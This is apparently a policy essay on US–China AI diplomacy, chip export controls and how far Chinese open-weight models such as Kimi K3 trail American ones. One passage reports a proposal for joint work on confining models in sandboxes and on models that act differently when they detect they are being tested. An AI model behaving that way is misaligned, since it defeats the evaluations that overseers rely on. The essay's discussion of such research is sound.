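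Qi's incident channel avoids much of the verification problem because it has few obligations that a government could break. Each government also has an interest in reporting real accidents, since neither country gains if the other mistakes a blackout for an act of war. The channel is therefore a good idea for malfunctions and for attacks by criminals or third parties, but it is nearly useless against deliberate deception, because a government carrying out a covert attack has every reason to lie.

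### What a notice gives away

Even a short message contains intelligence. In the hypothetical blackout, China tells the United States that its engineers noticed the intrusion and traced it to American servers within 50 minutes, which would be useful to an American planning a real attack on a Chinese power company. The United States, in turn, reveals how quickly it can find out who is using a rented server.

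Qi's template limits this damage without removing it, and he doesn't say who in each government would decide that an item was too sensitive to send. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides pass on limited information about incidents of concern and can begin with what is already public. Officials could then share more over time, without first negotiating a detailed list of what each side must disclose. But public information is least likely to exist in the first hours of a crisis, when Qi's channel is meant to be useful.

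Qi also mentions the distant possibility that the two countries could share some of their testing practices and some information about the safety of their algorithms, though this carries a greater risk of leaks.

Cai addresses the problem of secrets by requiring that sensitive technology stay closed. This rule is reasonable, but sharing test methods can also reveal sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps that would-be attackers find difficult, so anyone who reads the test learns what those steps are. A developer who has seen the questions can also train a model to pass the test.

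Other methods are safer to share. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that engineers from the two countries discuss how to keep models confined to sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. He also proposed exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Both subjects meet Cai's requirement fairly well, since learning to confine a model, for example, teaches an engineer little about making it more capable.

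### Propaganda and delay

A government that received an honest report of an accident could publish it as proof of American recklessness or Chinese incompetence. It could also reply that it was still investigating while its own operation continued. Qi's rule against settling blame would discourage accusations inside the channel, but he suggests no confidentiality rule and no deadline for replies. Without a deadline, Washington's reply, which takes 45 minutes in the hypothetical case, could easily take two days.

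Two Tsinghua scholars have started to fill in such details. Sun wants the governments to name the responsible departments and decide which incidents require a notice. Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Such rules would make a missing notice at least somewhat informative. If every notice is optional, a missing one could mean that nothing has happened, that nobody has noticed an incident or that someone is hiding an attack.

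Some Americans also distrust China's reasons for wanting talks. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat Beijing's diplomacy on AI rules as a campaign against the American lead. They mention a Chinese vice minister's speech at the UN in May 2026 and two Chinese experts' video appearance on Capitol Hill a week earlier. Americans who share this view will find confirmation in Cai's China Daily column. She wants a role in AI governance for BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which include China but not the United States.

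Cai has the opposite worry. In the column she warns that Washington could use "AI security" as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. Her principle of reciprocity offers both countries some protection, because neither could demand a type of report that it refused to provide, but it would not stop either from publicising the reports it received.

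The charge of delay is harder to answer, because some supporters of dialogue value talk even when it produces little. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis of Trump's Beijing visit by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, finds the conditions for comprehensive cooperation limited and concludes that the "procedural value" of communication is all the greater. This argument has some merit, since officials who already know each other will probably handle a crisis better. But almost any meeting succeeds by that standard, and an official who wanted to put off commitments could use the same argument to defend years of meetings.

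Well-intentioned efforts might also fail if governments lack capable staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate with other departments and authorise the next step. In the hypothetical blackout, someone in Washington would have 45 minutes to find the owner of a server, hear from a power company in Texas and clear a message to Beijing. Qi acknowledges that the work would involve many departments but does not say which should run the channel.

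He hopes that some of the preparation will happen in Track II dialogues, which he writes have already had "tangible policy impact", though he does not name the ones he means. Jiang is less impressed. He recalls a joint report involving the Carnegie Endowment on the danger cyberattacks pose to nuclear command systems, and says that policy did not reflect the dialogue's advice. The two may be thinking of different dialogues.

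Chinese and American scholars already meet often to discuss AI risks. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. In March 2026 a Peking University institute and the Safe AI Forum, an American group, brought together more than twenty scholars to discuss AI threats and international agreements, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). Tsinghua and Brookings have also produced three reports on AI terminology, which are useful because people using a communication channel must agree on the meaning of terms such as "degraded".

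Xiao Qian has suggested going further by holding joint or parallel exercises in which experts from both countries work through a hypothetical AI incident. An exercise based on a blackout like the one above would cost little and reveal no real secrets. It would also test whether officials could fill in Qi's five items before an admiral had to decide.

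## Do export controls hold China back?

Cai Cuihong leaves advanced chips off her list of subjects for cooperation, so even a successful agreement on AI risk would probably not cover the export controls. Chinese and American writers disagree about whether the controls work, partly because they mean different things by "work". The controls could limit how capable Chinese AI ever becomes. They could only delay Chinese companies, which would build the same models later and at greater cost. Or they could speed up the development of Chinese substitutes and leave China less dependent on American chips than if those chips had stayed on sale.

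A ban on chip exports might delay Chinese models for five years while giving Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to end the delay. So the state of Chinese models in 2026 doesn't show what effect the controls will have had by 2035.

### Cai on pressure and progress

Cai gave her fullest answer to Guancha in August 2026, a few weeks after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. She took the American alarm about K3 as a sign that the gap was narrowing. She said that several years of limits on chips and computing power had "failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier". She added that K3 still lagged behind the strongest closed American models, as its developers admitted.

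Guancha also asked whether more American pressure might make China's AI industry stronger. In the same reply, Cai said it might, but not automatically. Costs rise first, because companies pay more for chips or use worse ones. In the medium term they look for substitutes. Over a longer period the whole industry may reorganise around Chinese technology, and capability might jump only after that.

In Cai's view, whether export controls hold China back depends on whether it can make progress in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and the global spread of its products all at once. If companies only duplicate one another's projects or make inferior copies of foreign goods, pressure may "entrench the technology gap". Han and colleagues found something similar when they measured decoupling, with Chinese firms patenting more but earning less.

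Liu and Lee (2026) are more doubtful about the controls. In *Strategic Stalemates*, a law journal article, they argue that restrictions often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research, and that their long-term effectiveness is questionable. But a company that spends more on research to replace something it used to buy can still end up with a worse product, a possibility that Cai's sequence allows for.

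### Scarce chips and widely used models

Cai also thinks that the competition is changing from one "governed by scarcity" to one "governed by diffusion". Under scarcity, the country with the most advanced chips trains the most capable model and wins, while under diffusion the outcome also depends on how fast a model spreads, how many people use it and how many developers build on it. Export controls are designed for the first kind of competition, and although they can limit how many chips a Chinese company buys, they can't limit how many foreigners download its model.

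Cai expects Washington to respond with something close to a ban on Chinese models, even if it never announces one. It could put their developers on the Entity List, stop American firms from hosting the models, or use procurement rules and security warnings to make them legally risky. She believes Chinese companies could then stop chasing closed American models and compete for a worldwide community of open-source developers, which she sees as the result Washington fears most.

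K3's launch shows why open weights suit a company that is short of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the weights, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own chips.

American companies were already using earlier Kimi models in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Cursor had used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi K2.6 some of its "lower-level work". Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used another version to generate training data for its own model. In an interview published by Feng Zihan (2025), *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Shifts and China's Strategic Role*, Yao Xu of Fudan said that the greatest demand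 might shift to developing economies, where models that need less computing power, such as DeepSeek's, offer new possibilities.

K3 is an imperfect example of diffusion, though, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, which few companies in developing countries own. The others can rent the chips from a cloud provider, but then they depend on whoever owns the data centre.

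Chinese models' price advantage has also shrunk at the top of the market. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, though DeepSeek V4 cost only $0.87. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October at $10. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

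Cai qualifies the claim later in the interview. She says that model capabilities spread easily, but that chips, computing power, data and military applications remain scarce. Her argument is therefore a better reason to watch adoption as well as capability than to think that chip controls no longer matter.

### The weaknesses Cai sees in China

Cai's list of Chinese weaknesses begins with core technologies and the inputs to innovation. Advanced chips are the most obvious problem, which extends beyond design to shortages of advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging (the step that joins chips and memory into one unit) and the software developers need to use the chips. China has vast amounts of data, but industries and hospitals record it to different standards, have too few specialists to label it and find it hard to share. Experts in chip architecture and basic algorithms take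 a long time to train.

Cai's second concern is how to turn AI's many uses into a profitable industry. Chinese companies deploy AI quickly in factories, clinics and banks, but a system that works in a demonstration may not be reliable enough for a doctor. She also wants China to use its computing power more efficiently and avoid building the same facilities twice.

The last group is about the reach of Chinese AI abroad. She argues that publishing a good model isn't enough without developers and industries that build on it. Foreign customers also worry about data security and intellectual property, and political rivalry makes those worries worse. She suggests keeping some technologies more closed than others and improving licences and records of where a technology came from.

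American export controls directly affect only the chip part of this list. If Washington lifted them, Chinese hospitals would still have incompatible records. Funding is another difference that has little to do with chips. Cai cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which put American private investment in AI in 2025 at about 23 times China's. The figure leaves out Chinese government funds, so it overstates the difference in total spending. Still, a company with less money would train smaller models even if it could buy any chip.

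### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance but ahead of every other model compared. In its launch post, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), the company acknowledges "a noticeable gap in user experience". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 per cent without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming tasks, but Fable's safeguards had interfered on 35 per cent of the tasks, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

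Outside estimates usually measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model to match each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

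The delay was 64 days if counted to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, or 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service. Raschka compares only released models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Results in cybersecurity are less flattering. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's other estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

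| Estimate | Date | What the tests cover | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
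| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

In a later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the new Kimi had reached the level of an American model from June and that the gap had "broadly held".

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), K3 completed a long simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get such results from them. Those safeguards may also help explain the longer gap in cybersecurity, because a developer who copies a stronger model by distillation can collect fewer answers on subjects the model refuses to discuss.

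All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Yet Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, so a company's money, skill and willingness to publish its best work evidently matter too.

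In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind American models, and probably six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He thought the gap had shortened but warned that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in a month than they used to. If American models improve faster each year, a steady gap of four months can mean a growing difference in capability.

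### Doing more with fewer chips

K3 is also good evidence of how Chinese developers adapt to scarce computing power. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Much of the network is divided into 896 smaller networks, called "experts", and the model uses only 16 of them for each token. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training methods let it get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computation as its predecessor, K2.

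Moonshot became more efficient, but it also seems to have found much more computing power within a year, while the controls were in place. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token of text. *Kimi K2* (2025), that model's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training K3 on the same amount of text would have taken about 10²⁵, more than three times as many.

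Moonshot doesn't say in its K3 launch post which chips it used to train the model. It ran some of its tests on Nvidia's H20, although the official version of one test uses the stronger H100. It also tested how well K3 could speed up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, using Nvidia's H200 and a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor". K3 did about as well as Fable 5, and an early version of K3 had already done most of this work for Moonshot's own team. If models can rewrite such code cheaply, moving from Nvidia to Huawei chips will take fewer engineers, which will weaken one of the strongest reasons to stay with Nvidia.

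Chinese developers have been fairly open about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

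Moonshot's team makes a related argument about the whole field in its K3 report, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. The team argues that open-model developers have moved quickly on the later stages, such as practice on tasks and longer reasoning, but have barely increased the scale of basic training. If that continues, their models will become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. On this view, chip controls would hurt more over time, because clever methods can make up for a shortage of computing power only up to a point.

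The United States has far more computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. They also report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's capacity is a little over two years behind in computing power. The best Chinese models, however, are only three to seven months behind in performance.

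This comparison is rough, because it compares national totals with single models, and most American chips aren't training the next Claude or GPT at any given moment. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers either get far more from their chips than their share of the world's supply would predict or have sources of progress not reflected in the chip count.

### Why a small gap proves little

Cai is right that the controls did not keep Chinese models away from the frontier, but they may still have had an effect. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them, so Raschka's figure of 93 days is consistent with the controls having slowed Chinese companies, made no difference or helped them. Suppose the true gap is three months. If Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips would have caught up by now, the controls have set them back three months. If they would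 have been three months behind anyway, for lack of money or experience, the controls have made no difference. If the chip shortage forced them to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed, they might have been five months behind without it, and the controls have helped them.

Chinese companies may also have stayed close by getting round the controls, in ways that have different consequences for the future:

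- Smuggled chips would mean that the rules are sound on paper but badly enforced. Better policing could then widen the gap.
- Stockpiles, including the chips that Nvidia redesigned for China and sold legally until October 2023, would mean that the main effect is still to come. Old chips fall further behind each year and eventually wear out.
- Renting chips in foreign data centres gives a Chinese developer computing power without importing anything. Washington could restrict it, but the developer would still have learned how to train large models.
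- Distillation lets a developer catch up cheaply by copying what a stronger model can already do. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled". A company that relied on this method alone would stay close behind the leaders without overtaking them.

Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice, because it had limited imports of H200 chips. Its priorities had already begun to change by then. In an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, writes that the government had hoped Washington would relax its controls, but between July and August 2025 began to put more weight on chip security and on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition.

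Cui also describes an American proposal meant to keep China dependent on American chips. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, suggested that Washington allow sales of chips only slightly better than the best that China could make, and hold China's total computing capacity below 10 per cent of America's. Chinese chipmakers would then struggle to sell their products at home. The proposal implies that an outright ban helps Chinese substitutes, which is one of Cai's main points.

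### China's controls on rare earths

China has tried similar controls on goods it supplies. On 9 October 2025 its Commerce Ministry announced controls on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Companies at least half owned by a listed organisation would face the same restrictions as their owner. Washington had adopted a similar ownership rule ten days earlier. By Cui's account, that rule raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

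Cui defends the Chinese rules as a reciprocal response and calls them more restrained than the American ones. He also describes mutual dependence as normal in world trade, but his own chronology shows how effectively countries can use it as a weapon. In May 2025 the United States halted sales of chip-design software to Chinese customers, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare earth exports. In London the next month, China agreed to process licence applications and the United States agreed to withdraw a series of restrictions. The United States had always insisted that export controls were a non-negotiable security matter, and Cui thinks this was probably the first time it had given any ground on them in talks with China.

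In November 2025, after a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, each government suspended its new ownership rule for a year, but the main rules on AI chips stayed in place.

Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies took up the subject a few weeks later, on 19 December, at a seminar for younger scholars and policy researchers from institutions including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Alibaba's research institute and the Commerce Ministry's think tank. *IISS, PKU Hosts Seminar on China-U.S. Strategic Competition* (Qin, 2025) reports the participants' views collectively, so readers can't attribute them to a particular speaker or to the institute.

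The participants thought that the two countries were now competing over "upstream resources", the materials at the start of a supply chain, and that American controls had economic as well as security purposes. They advised China to strengthen basic research, win over third countries, explain its policy better abroad, and apply "differentiated" controls of its own that it would keep adjusting as conditions changed. They also wanted more research on the scope and purpose of China's controls. China had recently used these controls with some success, so the request suggests that Beijing began using them before it had fully worked out its doctrine.

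Parts of this advice are hard to combine. "Differentiated" controls presumably mean easier licences for some buyers or uses than for others, so that a German carmaker could buy magnets but an American missile manufacturer could not. But the seminar also discussed "tiered discrimination" in export controls, and Cui defends the Chinese rules on the grounds that they do not discriminate in principle. Sorting customers into friends and rivals would make Beijing's system look more like the American one that Chinese scholars criticise.

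Winning over third countries is harder still if the rules apply to their factories. Cai told Guancha that China should help countries such as France and Japan avoid depending on a single source, rather than replace their dependence on America with dependence on China. But China is the source they depend on for rare earths. Each use of this leverage weakens it by giving foreign governments more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, just as American chip controls give China more reason to pay for chip plants. New refineries take years to build, so the leverage may last for some time.

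Trade law does not offer China an easy remedy either. World Trade Organization rules let a government restrict trade to protect its essential security. Liu and Lee argue for reading that exception narrowly, so that it would not cover commercial AI chips or models, even those that also have military uses. This reading would help China's complaint against the American chip rules, but it would also make China's own controls on civilian sales of rare earths harder to defend.

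### Evidence that could settle the question

The evidence supports Cai's first claim and the early part of her sequence. Chinese models have come close to the frontier despite the controls, and Chinese developers have had to work with less computing power than they wanted. Companies applied to send far more Nvidia and AMD chips to China than Washington approved. The strongest claims on either side, that the controls are useless or that they have already made China stronger, go well beyond what anyone has measured.

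To find out how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI, researchers would need to know how many chips the main Chinese developers own or rent, where they got them, and which training runs they postponed or made smaller. Moonshot and DeepSeek could provide much of this information, but a company that had bought smuggled chips would be unlikely to disclose it.

The most useful figure for judging whether China can replace foreign chips with its own would be the number of working AI chips its factories make each year, along with the chips' memory and power use. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence than any government target, especially if its developer also reported the training cost.

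Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales case by case didn't really test whether a chip shortage was holding China back, because the published licensing records don't show that the approved chips were delivered. If large numbers had arrived and Chinese models had then caught up quickly, the earlier shortage would have looked like the main obstacle.

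## Can talks on AI risk survive the rivalry?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. The new controls did not stop the two governments from talking, but it is unclear whether the talks have produced commitments that either government could hold the other to, because much of what officials have announced exists only in speeches and interviews.

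### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV News. They issued no joint statement. In its account of the meeting, Beijing noted its objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

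The two delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, meeting Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to different aims. Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

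The written result came six months later in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not define human control or set up a way to verify it.

About two weeks after Lima, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026. The new controls may have contributed to the gap, but so may the change of president in January 2025.

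### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda or date, but AI Safety in China quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as expecting talks "within the next four to eight weeks", aimed at keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

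The talks took about eighteen weeks to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit to the United States. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

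Xi's visit produced the closest thing to a joint text, a pair of nearly identical sentences published by the White House and China's State Council. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

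They also differ on what to call the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution whenever an official of one government reports an agreement that the other hasn't published.

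Stan also points out that the White House did not define an "incident". American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could cover a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but might leave out an accident in a Chinese hospital or factory.

### Shenzhen and the promised November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

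Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is more general and does not mention military AI, model testing or the incident channel. Xi asked for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

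Bessent claimed much more on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The broadest of these three rules would bar a drone from picking its own target. The narrowest would let a commander approve an operation in the morning and leave drones to pick targets for the rest of the day. Any of the three would go well beyond the Lima statement, which asks for human control only over nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

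By early December there seems to have been no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or Washington may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so the governments may still announce something.

| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What individuals have said |
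|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate national accounts, no joint statement | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons; both countries develop military AI prudently | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI, in China's announcement | Bessent: talks within eight weeks, aimed at keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange in or by November, and an incident channel | Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society: the channel is already operating |
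| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for human control of AI, and a plan for the overall relationship, in China's account | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions |

Rudd's remark comes from the CCTV report of 5 October, and he qualified it with "as far as I know". The remark is hard to reconcile with EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which found six weeks later that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

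### Did the scholars influence the agreements?

The governments have agreed to several things the scholars wanted. Before the presidents met in May, Zhao Minghao of Fudan called for renewed government talks. On 14 May, during Trump's visit, his colleague Cai Cuihong asked for incident reporting. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposed an incident channel before the September agreement.

This order doesn't show that officials took the idea from them, since many other people were asking for the same things. AI Safety in China records that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue in January 2026. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents two days before Cai did. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI,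 told CCTV that the company had discussed something like the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

Officials could also have influenced the scholars. Rudd says the two governments had already agreed in principle to the channel in May. Scholars who advise ministries may hear what officials are planning and then argue for it in public, so an article can come out before an agreement without having caused it. The scholars' private reports could also have mattered more than anything they published.

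Better evidence would be a distinctive detail that appeared first in an article and then in an official text. Qi's proposal has several, including five questions about an anomaly and a rule against settling blame, but the September texts contain none. Almost anyone who knew about the Cold War hotline could have written their single sentence on the channel.

### How Chinese specialists judged the talks

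Beijing calls the new relationship "constructive strategic stability". Xi uses the phrase much more broadly than nuclear strategists use "strategic stability". In Xinhua's account of the White House talks in September, he describes a relationship built mainly on cooperation, with limited competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace.

Some specialists had already applied the idea to AI. During the May summit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, listed AI among the areas where the two countries needed such stability. It argued that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to organise a global response.

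At Fudan, Cai and the AI centre expected more modest results. Their counterparts at Tsinghua were somewhat more impatient. In September, Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the decision to start a dialogue was significant, but thought it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Sun Chenghao told China Daily on 24 September that the two countries were increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting the whole relationship. Zhou Bo was less demanding, saying, "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing."

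The scholars made all of these comments before the White House and the State Council published the September terms. They were judging the decision to talk, and they might be less forgiving of an incident channel set up without defining an incident.

### Safety talks and chip talks at the same table

In US–China relations over AI, Sun distinguished competition over chips, models and export controls from shared risks such as cyberattacks and runaway AI agents. Zhao's idea of taking up one subject at a time also depends on keeping such issues separate, but the governments have mostly linked them.

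The September discussion in New York was part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the Chinese version of its statement, the ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads. The ministry expected to handle the follow-up through the same mechanism.

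The Foreign Ministry seems to have a smaller role. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the questions to the Chinese department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the 2024 talks, whereas Bessent runs the Treasury.

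This arrangement has advantages because He and Bessent meet often, have their presidents' confidence, and can keep discussing a subject that lower-level officials would drop. But they also negotiate tariffs and other trade restrictions, so either could offer progress on AI safety in return for a trade concession, or withhold it after a new export rule. They will also need engineers to take part, or the dialogue could repeat the Geneva mismatch, this time with trade officials on both sides.

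Bessent told CNBC that the rule about humans in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American officials see slowing Chinese AI as part of safety.

### Who asks for relief from export controls?

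None of the proposals by Zhao, Cai and Qi makes relief from export controls a condition for talks. Cai comes closest to setting a political condition, because she asks for reciprocity. In May she wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Washington could meet that demand by exchanging equivalent information, without selling China more chips.

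China's leaders have not set such a condition in public either. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He presumably had the controls in mind, but in the next sentence he offered to continue the AI dialogue.

Beijing may still bargain harder in private. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues the governments need to address, along with open-source models and China's access to American ones. Access could become a practical problem even if neither government bargains over it. If the two countries want to compare their tests of dangerous capabilities, Chinese testers would ideally run them on the best American models, which American companies increasingly try to stop people in China from using. Reporting an incident, such as a malfunctioning agent, requires no access to American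 models or chips.

Whether the talks can survive depends on what they are for. The two governments can still warn each other about accidents under strict controls, because both benefit whoever is ahead. Joint testing is more vulnerable to the rivalry because each government would learn something about how strong the other's models are.

### The case that rivalry will empty the talks

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, found that the May summit produced few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. Heritage expected future meetings to be about "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks", without resolving the main conflicts. This scepticism is about the relationship in general, and it leaves some room for safety talks, since an incident channel is a way of limiting risks.

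Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, has a more specific objection. After the September agreement, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A few days after Xi's visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing therefore hopes the talks will help to build the global governance of AI that Washington has promised to prevent. Trump was also reluctant in September to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

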